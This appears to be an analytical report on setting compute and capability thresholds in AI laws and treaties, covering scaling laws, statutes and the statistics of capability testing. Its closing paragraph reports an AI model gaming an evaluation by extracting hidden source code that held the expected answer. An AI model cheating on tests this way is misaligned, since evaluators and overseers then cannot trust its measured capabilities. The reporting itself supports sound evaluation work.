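# Setting binding compute and capability limits in AI agreements when the link to harm is uncertain

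## What a binding threshold does, and which numbers exist

A compute threshold is an amount of computation set in a law or an agreement. Using more than that amount to build an AI system triggers a legal consequence. Since 2023 the United States, the European Union, California and New York have all adopted such thresholds, mostly to decide which companies must report to the government. An agreement between countries could go further and forbid systems above a threshold. But nobody knows how much computation makes serious harm possible. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to how capable a system will be, which is itself only a rough guide to how dangerous it is.

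### What officials count, and why

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model, that is, to adjust its internal values by exposing it to data. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point, such as multiplying 2.5 by 3.1. The total is different from a chip's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has traveled.

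*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the A100, an older Nvidia AI chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a developer needs roughly 1,000 chips running for a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten times as many to reach 10^26. Real runs need more because chips do not work at their rated speed throughout. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's language model GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much.

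Training compute is a proxy that officials measure because they cannot measure the harm itself in time. Drink-driving law likewise relies on breath alcohol, which police can measure before a crash happens. Belfield points out that developers often learn what an AI system can do only after they have trained it, or even released it, and by then somebody may have stolen it. They can estimate training compute before the run starts. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check the figure, and that cheating is hard because a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold generally ends up with a weaker model. But they consider compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm.

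The main alternative is a capability threshold, which is based on what a system can do in tests. For example, a rule could apply to any model that breaks into a well-defended practice network without human help. Such a rule is much more closely tied to the harm, but nobody can apply it with confidence until there is a model to test.

### Triggers, caps and two kinds of mistake

A threshold can be a trigger or a cap. Exceeding a trigger starts duties such as reporting, testing or asking for approval. For example, a rule might require developers to publish a safety plan if they train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Exceeding a cap is forbidden, so a cap of 10^26 FLOP would ban that training altogether.

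Either kind of threshold can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a dangerous system that the threshold lets through, such as a model trained with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP that is very good at hacking. A false alarm is a harmless system that the threshold catches, such as an enormous weather model under a rule based only on compute. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses, and raising it does the reverse.

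Under a trigger a false alarm costs paperwork. The developer of the harmless model files reports, runs some tests and carries on. Under a cap the harmless model never comes into being, and the public loses whatever it would have been good for. So a cap needs a stronger justification, and it is possible to say how much stronger. Let *p* be the probability that a system above the line is dangerous, *D* the net harm such a system would do, *r* the share of that harm which the rule prevents, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. The rule does more good than damage when

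*p* × *r* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *rD*).

In an invented example, a dangerous system does $100 billion of damage. A trigger costs $5 million in paperwork per false alarm, and the reports and tests prevent a tenth of the damage. The trigger is then worth having once *p* exceeds 0.05 percent. A cap prevents all of the damage, but each false alarm means losing a system worth $5 billion, so *p* has to exceed 4.8 percent, about 95 times as much. If the trigger already exists, the cap prevents only the remaining nine tenths of the damage, and *p* has to exceed 5.3 percent.

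The result depends heavily on *D*. If the damage is $100 trillion, the same cap is worth having at any probability above 0.005 percent. Much of the disagreement about caps comes from different estimates of *D*, because people who expect catastrophe need far less evidence about a particular number than people who expect ordinary accidents.

The formula omits what officials learn after they set a threshold. If crossing it triggers tests, the results show which models were harmless, so officials can see whether they set the threshold too low. Under a cap, nobody trains the forbidden systems, so officials never get direct evidence of false alarms. Heim and Koessler would accept precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided that regulators can remove them later if they prove unnecessary. Otherwise they want regulators to use compute as an "initial filter" and to base what a developer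 must do on closer examination. Pistillo and colleagues take much the same position.

Timing favors the cap, because tests on a finished model come too late to prevent a harm that arises during training, or to stop a thief who copies the model before the tests are over. Lessons from a first failure are of no use if that failure is irreversible. Belfield describes an arrangement between a cap and a trigger, in which regulators would examine a large training run in advance, as they do with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments, and would refuse it unless they were satisfied that the risk was low. Legally this is a trigger, since crossing the threshold only starts an examination, but it works like a cap for a developer whose application fails.

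### The numbers in law

Pistillo and colleagues date the first compute threshold used in practice to October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required developers to notify the federal government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

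The European Union still presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the July 2026 consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*. Such capabilities class it as a model "with systemic risk". California followed in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's archive of AI legislation reproduces in full as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026). The act's duties are in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and its penalties are in another version of the same amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

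| Law | Number | Legal force | What follows from crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Binding regulation, in force | The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None since January 20, 2025 | While the order stood: notice to the government, a report on how the company protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests |
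| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | State statute, enacted September 29, 2025; up to $1 million per violation | A public report with each new model; notice of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
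| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | State statute, effective January 1, 2027; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Largely the Californian duties, but notice of incidents within 72 hours; large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state |

All of these thresholds trigger obligations, and none forbids a training run because of its size. New York comes closest, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But this is a registration requirement that does not depend on how dangerous the model is. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

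In both American states, the heavier duties and the fines depend on revenue as well as compute. A company with revenue under $500 million that trains a model above 10^26 operations must still publish a report, but the main penalty clauses cover only "large" developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's 2026 amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. The governor signed the act on December 19, 2025 and the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, combined 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it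 in 2024.

In the EU, the Commission can give a model below 10^25 FLOP the same classification as one above it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the size and quality of the data, and the kinds of input and output. Commission guidelines also set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the guidelines allow exceptions for models on either side of this threshold. They give a weather model as one example of a system likely to fall outside the general-purpose category, so the false alarm described above should not happen in Europe.

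These numbers are set relative to the most advanced models and are not estimates of where danger begins. The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it still covers models "at the frontier". In the same statute, the legislature concedes that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. In 2024, Belfield described 10^26 FLOP as larger than any training run up to then. Setting a trigger this way is defensible, because nobody has yet examined the newest and largest models. A treaty that adopted 10^26 as a cap because the number is familiar would be relying on a figure that legislators chose for another purpose.

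### Commitments between states

None of these numbers is binding between countries. The EU AI Act comes closest, since it applies in 27 countries, but its threshold puts duties on companies and does not limit what governments may build. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) lists the existing training-compute regimes as the EU act, the revoked American order and an emerging British code of practice without statutory force. The list omits the two American states and contains no treaty. In China, legal scholars drafted an AI law in 2024 that names compute as one of several criteria for stricter supervision but gives no figure.

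Proposals go much further. Belfield sketches an International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would monitor national rules for large training runs, and a Secure Chips Agreement that would let only compliant countries import the most advanced chips. Another proposal is a treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. These proposals would turn a national reporting threshold into an obligation between governments, and setting such a cap requires some view of where the danger lies.

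### Three separate uncertainties

The danger point is the smallest training compute with which an unacceptably dangerous system could be built at a given date. Its value is unknown. Heim and Koessler describe high uncertainty about the risk from models of different sizes. Measuring compute more accurately would not remove this uncertainty, because a regulator could know exactly how much compute was used to train every model and still not know which models were dangerous. Negotiators can still leave a safety margin, a deliberate distance between the limit and their best estimate of the danger point.

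Measuring compute is a separate and apparently smaller problem. In 2024 there was no standard method, and authorities disagreed about whether to include the work done on a model after its main training run. California and New York include it, but Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because it usually used about 1 percent as much compute as the main run, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Errors of that size are small compared with the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds, and an agreement can allow for them by setting a tolerance, an excess that the parties agree not to treat as a violation. Capability is much harder to measure. Improvements made after the main run can raise a model's performance as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would, so a test result depends on which improvements the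 tester has tried.

Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, which would take the frontier from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about twenty months. Meanwhile, better methods and data, or algorithmic progress, reduce the compute a given ability requires, so models can become dangerous at lower levels of training compute. Developers can also use more compute when a model is answering than when it is learning. Ansari gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in a design that uses more compute when answering. An agreement can provide for such changes with a revision clause that sets out who may change the threshold, on what evidence and by what vote. The clause would have to allow both increases and decreases. Heim and Koessler see reason to lower a threshold as methods improve, and to raise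 it if the models it covers turn out to pose little risk or if cheaper computation brings ever smaller developers under rules meant for the largest.

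## How training compute relates to dangerous capability

The case for using training compute as a proxy for harm depends on four links. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to raise test scores, higher scores suggest greater ability in practice, and greater ability makes greater harm possible. Heim and Koessler describe nearly the same chain and stress that none of its correlations is perfect. The correlation across the whole chain can be much weaker than the correlation at any one link. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has a correlation of 0.8, that the relationships are linear, and that each step depends only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and harm would then be 0.8^4, or about 0.41, and compute would account for only about 17 percent of the variation in harm.

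### From compute to prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Researchers call its prediction error the loss. A loss of 1.92 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 15 percent, and a lower loss means a higher probability.

Developers can estimate training compute, *C*, from the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*:

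*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to compute the model's prediction and about four more to compute how the parameters should change. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) calls these steps the forward and backward passes.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for two models that can be used to check the formula. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP. This is 2 percent above its compute budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the amount DeepMind had used to train an earlier model, Gopher. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 5.04 × 10^23 FLOP, about an eighth too low. Errors of this size hardly matter when legal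 thresholds are ten times apart.

To find out how the loss depends on size and data, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula, known as a scaling law:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* lists the fitted constants as *E* = 1.693, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. The table applies them to three ways of allocating roughly the same compute. The third model is invented.

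| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6 × *N* × *D* | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.92 |
| Small model, trained for longer | 8 billion | 12 trillion | 5.8 × 10^23 | 1.95 |

As predicted, Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, though it had only a quarter of the parameters. It scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher.

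This is the best-supported link in the chain, but it doesn't show where danger begins. If a developer divides extra compute well between parameters and data, the constants imply that ten times as much compute removes about 30 percent of the reducible loss, the part above *E*. A model at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have a loss of about 1.84, and a model at the American threshold of 10^26 about 1.79. The curve between them is smooth, with no kink that a negotiator could cite. Both figures are also long extrapolations. In one of their three experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues compared models at nine fixed compute budgets, the largest of which was 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

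The formula holds only while methods and data stay the same. Its constants describe transformers, the standard design for language models, trained in a particular way on a particular body of text. In 2020, for example, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should put most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues later traced this error partly to the fixed training schedule that Kaplan's team had used for every run, which made models trained on less data look worse than they were. For two years developers had been building models that were too big for their data. Correcting the balance between model size and data made better models possible with no extra compute.

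Later work has changed the constants again, but has changed the general shape less. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applied the same formula to models that produce text by gradually refining a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. The exponents were similar, but the best use of a given compute budget was to train a correspondingly smaller model on 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) covers the case where developers run short of text and train on the same text repeatedly. A large model then starts to memorize the text, and further compute can make its predictions on new text worse. The Chinchilla formula has no term for this effect, and a formula that includes one made better predictions in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests.

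Developers also depart from the formula's optimum for commercial reasons. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers train small models on far more data than this ratio implies because small models are cheaper to run. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table has a lower predicted loss than Gopher at one thirty-fifth of the size. A compute threshold does not distinguish between the two, although many more people could afford to run the smaller one.

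### From prediction error to test scores

A lower loss means that a model predicts text better on average, but it does not show which tasks the model can now do. Researchers test that with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, usually scored by the share the model gets right.

Scores generally rise as the loss falls, but Heim and Koessler list two complications. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although for some of these the normal pattern returned at still larger sizes. Scores can also jump when the loss has barely moved, often because a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will finish the task in 11 percent of attempts. At 90 percent per step it will finish 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it will finish 90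 percent of the time. Steady improvement in the steps looks like a sudden new ability to anyone who sees only the final score. Researchers could in principle forecast the jump by tracking the steps, but they would have to know in advance which steps to track.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, regards the link between training compute and dangerous capability as the weak point of compute thresholds. She argues that researchers have shown scaling laws to hold only for a model's loss, while governments need to know when particular dangerous abilities will appear. The ability to write computer code, for example, has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have been erratic, and many published scaling laws rest on fewer than 100 models. A government choosing a threshold that should last for years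 also has to extrapolate much further than a developer planning its next training run, and predictions are worst at that range.

### From test scores to harm

A high benchmark score may overstate what a model can do, because developers can tune a model to a well-known benchmark or accidentally train it on the questions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. A score may also understate ability, because people rarely use a model alone. Ansari notes that a modest model can become a powerful agent with tools, a memory and a program that lets it work in a loop. Hooker makes a similar point about systems that combine several models, none of which would cross a threshold by itself.

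Even if we knew exactly what a model could do, we wouldn't know how much harm it would cause. Heim and Koessler name three other factors, none of which depends on how the developer trained the model: whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people have both the desire and the means to misuse it, and how well society copes with attacks and failures. Greater ability can also reduce some risks, since a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes and may be harder to trick. Heim and Koessler say that nobody has the data to tell whether greater ability raises risk more than it lowers it. Hooker observes that two models trained with the same compute can also pose very different risks if only one was trained to refuse harmful requests.

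In biology, a compute threshold can cover models that show no clear added risk and miss models with relevant abilities. By 2024 a model called xTrimoPGLM had used about six times the compute of the revoked American order's lower threshold for biological models, and Hooker saw no sign that it was markedly riskier than its predecessors. Galactica-120B, a general science model, could work with biological sequences but probably fell outside the rule because most of its training data was not biological sequences. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit specialized biological tools. Such tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and their abilities depend more on data quality.

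### How fast the required compute falls

Algorithmic progress shifts the whole chain over time, and estimates of its rate vary enormously.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Chips also deliver about 1.3 times as many operations per dollar each year, so the cost of a given ability falls almost fourfold a year. Both rates describe past progress, which could become faster if AI systems take over more of the research.

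*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) arrives at a higher figure by a more direct method. The study places models on a common scale of capability and, among those within a narrow band, measures how much less compute the later ones needed. The median estimate was a tenfold reduction a year, approximately, but individual estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold. The study calls the method "quite unreliable" because there are so few models to compare. It also estimates how much capability rose each year at a fixed level of compute. Those estimates varied widely too, from 0.1 to 1.6 units on the study's scale, with a median of 0.4.

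Part of the spread comes from converting changes over short periods into annual rates. If a model needs a fifth of the compute of a similar one released a month earlier, the annualized reduction is a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Models in the same band also differ in capability, so some apparent savings come from the later model being slightly weaker.

A study's result also depends on what it holds constant. If developers find a better way to train a finished model to follow instructions, its test scores rise but the prediction error (loss) from the main training run stays the same, so a study based on loss will miss the improvement. A study based on test scores will count it, but will also count any tuning to the tests as progress. There is also reason to expect the compute needed for an existing ability to fall faster than the frontier advances, because developers who follow know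 that the ability is possible, can read about the methods, and can often learn from the first model's answers.

Uncertainty about the rate of progress is large enough to matter for a treaty. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years. If it falls by a factor of ten, the same drop would take one year. At the extremes of the range in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the drop would take more than three years or less than five months.

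### Getting more from the same training run

Developers can also improve a model without a larger training run. Hooker reports that post-training, the work done after the main run, improves performance 5- to 20-fold. Heim and Koessler, citing the same research, describe the benefit as equivalent to an increase in compute, which would be a much smaller gain. Under the scaling law, even twenty times the compute removes only about 37 percent of the reducible loss.

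Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators allow for post-training with a buffer of about one order of magnitude. They doubt that post-training lets a model skip several generations. Some techniques work better on larger models, so the largest models stay ahead as all models improve. This is reassuring for a regulator who wants to find the most capable models, but much less so for one who wants to keep every model below a fixed level of ability, because smaller and smaller training runs will be able to reach that level whether or not the ranking changes.

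Inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers, is a bigger problem. A model can reason longer before answering, or try many times and keep the best attempt. If it solves a problem in 10 percent of attempts and can recognize a correct solution, 20 independent attempts give it an 88 percent chance of success. Most of that gain disappears if it can't tell good answers from bad ones. So extra inference helps most with work that is easy to check, such as writing code that can be tested.

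*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference scaling threatens the whole approach of using training compute thresholds, since extra inference compute could raise a model trained below a threshold to the level of models above it. But the gains eventually level off. A model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it, and getting past such a plateau takes substantial research. On one set of puzzles, though, performance kept improving across a ten-thousandfold increase. Counting inference compute toward the threshold would not easily solve the problem, because the total would then depend partly on how the model is used, and a user could put a legal model over the limit by running it for longer.

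In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute, so a threshold that counts only the student's training run can underestimate its capability. The preamble to the EU AI Act partly addresses this by counting compute used to generate synthetic data.

Distillation is probably a less serious problem for a cap than it looks, provided the cap comes early. A student model does not usually learn to do much that its teacher cannot, so if nobody may train a teacher above the cap, distillation spreads abilities that already exist below it. If some developers already have models above the cap, they can keep distilling those models into smaller ones after the agreement takes effect, unless the agreement also covers how existing models are used.

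### Harm from small models

The most direct evidence that thresholds miss harmful systems comes from *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), published by RAND, an American research organization. Puri collected test scores for more than 5,000 openly available language models and tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given score. The size needed to average 35 percent across six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year, and the sizes needed to reach other scores followed the same trend.

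Puri then estimated how much computing power various forms of online abuse would require, including disinformation and fraud. Consumer hardware was enough for nearly all of them. Controlling smaller amounts of compute would not work well, because a limit low enough to stop the abuse would stop legitimate work first. Puri measured a selection of ordinary business and scientific uses, such as transcribing calls and predicting the structure of proteins, and every one of them needed more computing power than the abuses did.

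In these findings, "low-compute" means fewer than 30 billion parameters, which is a poor guide to training compute. By the formula above, training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the 10^24 limit that some have proposed for a treaty. Puri's hardware estimates also cover the cost of running a model, not of training it. Puri accepts that it is "not totally proven" that models this small are good enough to carry out the abuses, though experiments suggest they are. In one that Puri cites, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

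Puri's results are strong evidence that a threshold at 10^25 FLOP will not protect the public from everyday abuse such as fraud and disinformation. These harms are serious, but people propose international caps to prevent catastrophic harm, and the results are weak evidence about how much training compute makes that possible. However, if abilities keep moving into smaller models at anything like this speed, a dangerous ability that first appears in a very large model will soon appear in smaller ones.

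### Whether the proxy is good enough

Heim and Koessler accept most of these weaknesses and argue that the cruder a proxy is, the less burdensome and final its consequences should be. American environmental regulators, for example, first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then carry out a full risk assessment. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose to society. That threshold has to identify platforms worth examining, not the exact point at which they become dangerous. Compute also has the advantage of tracking cost. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so the duties fall mainly on companies that can afford them.

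Hooker calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She says none of the governments that adopted 10^25 or 10^26 has given a scientific reason for choosing that number over a larger or smaller one. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data, but both problems appear far below either threshold. Fixed limits work for blood alcohol or birth weight because the relationship between the measure and the risk hardly changes from year to year. In AI that relationship changes constantly, so she would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically and combines compute with other measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes the same case for policymakers. Cohere develops AI, and Hooker headed its research lab, so the company has an interest in the outcome.

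Some of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it first appears because it compares models by parameter count, while the thresholds are set in training compute. She shows that small models increasingly beat large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion, and the best daily scores of models under 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard roughly doubled in two years, from 39 to 77 percent. But as the table above shows, training a small model can take as much compute as training one 35 times its size if the developer uses enough data. A fair test would compare models released at about the same time but trained with different amounts of compute.

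The two sides disagree most clearly about how quickly the link between compute and risk would weaken, and Hooker was closer to the truth. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected any weakening to be gradual. A year later Heim co-authored *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. It finds that the correlation between the compute of the main training run and capability has already weakened, citing inference compute, synthetic data and models that learn by practicing against themselves as reasons. It adds that its recommendations would probably have been different had it been written a year earlier.

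Heim and Koessler's position on whether to use compute at all has held up better. Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best available proxy before a model is deployed. Ansari goes further than Hooker in one respect, calling the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", but would still keep thresholds as a first screening. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want governments to be able to change both the metric and the threshold value. Critics have proposed many better indicators of risk, but most require a finished model.

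However, a fixed compute threshold soon becomes a poor filter. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Erben and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so a 10^25 threshold would by then be too broad for that purpose.

None of this makes a strong case for a cap. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports compute thresholds as a filter but opposes using them to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, which is what a cap does. Similarly, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds for duties such as registration but calls for careful cost-benefit analysis before a government restricts the models themselves.

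A compute filter works if the models trained with the most compute are usually among the most capable at the time, which evidence from 2025 and 2026 still broadly supports. But a cap on dangerous systems works only if a given amount of compute keeps producing roughly the same capability from year to year. Erben and colleagues advise against using compute to track a fixed level of capability, because improving methods make such tracking harder every year. States could instead set a cap at the size of the largest existing training run. They would then need to believe only that today's largest models are tolerable and that models below the cap will improve slowly enough for someone to notice before one becomes dangerous.

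## Limits defined by what a system can do

Detecting that a model is becoming dangerous before it does any damage requires testing it. An agreement could set a capability threshold, which is a limit based on the results of such tests. This limit would still work if better development methods let a small model do what only a large one could do before. But two competent testers can use different, well-justified testing methods on the same model and get results that differ severalfold.

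### Writing the rule

A ban on systems "capable of serious cyberattacks" would be too vague to enforce. A usable rule has to specify a task, a success rate, and the tools and help the system is given. For example, the ban might cover any system that can break into at least 10 of 20 practice networks when given internet access, 48 hours per network and no hints from people.

Whether a capability limit covers a system can depend entirely on which task is used to measure it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research work without help. In October 2026 they succeeded at 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates by type of work were 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. A rule with a 50 percent threshold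 would therefore cover these agents if it measured monitoring, but not if it measured either of the other two tasks.

The rule also has to specify which version of the model it applies to. A model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to, and someone who stole it could retrain it to stop refusing. Testers therefore need a version without the safeguards. They also need to know how many attempts the model gets, since extra attempts raise its success rate.

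Testing can begin no earlier than during training, on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. But a checkpoint may seem less able than the finished model because it has not been through post-training. A capability threshold therefore cannot stop a developer from creating the first system that crosses it, except by luck. It can block that system's release, require its deletion, or block the next training run.

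### The levels developers use

The largest developers already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. The table paraphrases two levels from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and two from Anthropic's policy.

| Level | What puts a system there |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | It can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit flaws that matter in practice |
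| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | It can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | It can significantly help more capable groups to make new weapons that could do far more damage |

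OpenAI's cyber levels depend mainly on how much the system can do by itself, while Anthropic's depend on whom the system helps and what they could build with it. None of the four definitions contains a success rate, so somebody has to decide what "many" or "significantly" means for each model. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. That judgment may be right, but a government that had only the definition could reasonably have reached the opposite one.

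*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability thresholds, which take account of whether the developer has adequate safeguards, from red lines, which mark abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. A red line is a cap, while the levels in the table work as triggers. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. A treaty that banned models meeting OpenAI's definition of Critical would attach a much more severe consequence to that definition than the company does.

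### Acting before the evidence is clear

Both companies have applied stricter controls before they knew whether a model had reached the capability level that called for them. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as High in cyber as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. On August 7, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It formally classified the model more than three weeks later.

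A "cannot rule out" rule determines who bears the burden of doubt, and its effect can be calculated. Suppose an agreement bans any system whose true success rate is 50 percent or more, and testers estimate that rate from 20 tasks. If the tasks are independent, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a biased coin. The simplest rule bans a system that succeeds at 10 or more tasks. Under that rule, a harmless system with a true rate of 40 percent will be banned about 24 percent of the time, and a dangerous one with a true rate of 60 percent will be allowed about 13 percent of the time.

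A more cautious rule would ban the system unless the test rules out a true rate of 50 percent. At the usual 5 percent significance level, it would ban any system with 6 or more successes. The opposite rule would allow the system unless the test shows that its rate is above 50 percent, which takes 15 successes.

| Rule | Successes out of 20 that lead to a ban | False alarm, true rate 40% | Miss, true rate 60% |
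|---|---|---|---|
| Ban at half | 10 or more | 24% | 13% |
| Ban unless the test rules danger out | 6 or more | 87% | 0.2% |
| Ban only if the test proves danger | 15 or more | 0.2% | 87% |

So negotiators could agree on the task, the tools and the 50 percent threshold and still settle very little. Testing on more tasks would help. With 100 tasks, the simplest rule produces about 3 percent false alarms and 2 percent misses, and the cautious rule's false alarms fall from 87 to 38 percent. But 100 realistic attacks on practice networks are expensive to build, and if many of them depend on the same trick, they provide less information than 100 independent attacks would.

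Repeated testing creates another loophole. A system with a true rate of 60 percent escapes the simplest rule 13 percent of the time on a single 20-task test, but about 34 percent of the time if the developer may run the test three times and submit the lowest score. An agreement would need to specify who chooses the tasks and which result counts.

### The same model, several scores

Adding tasks reduces the error from chance but does not resolve disagreements over scoring. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, provides the clearest example. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

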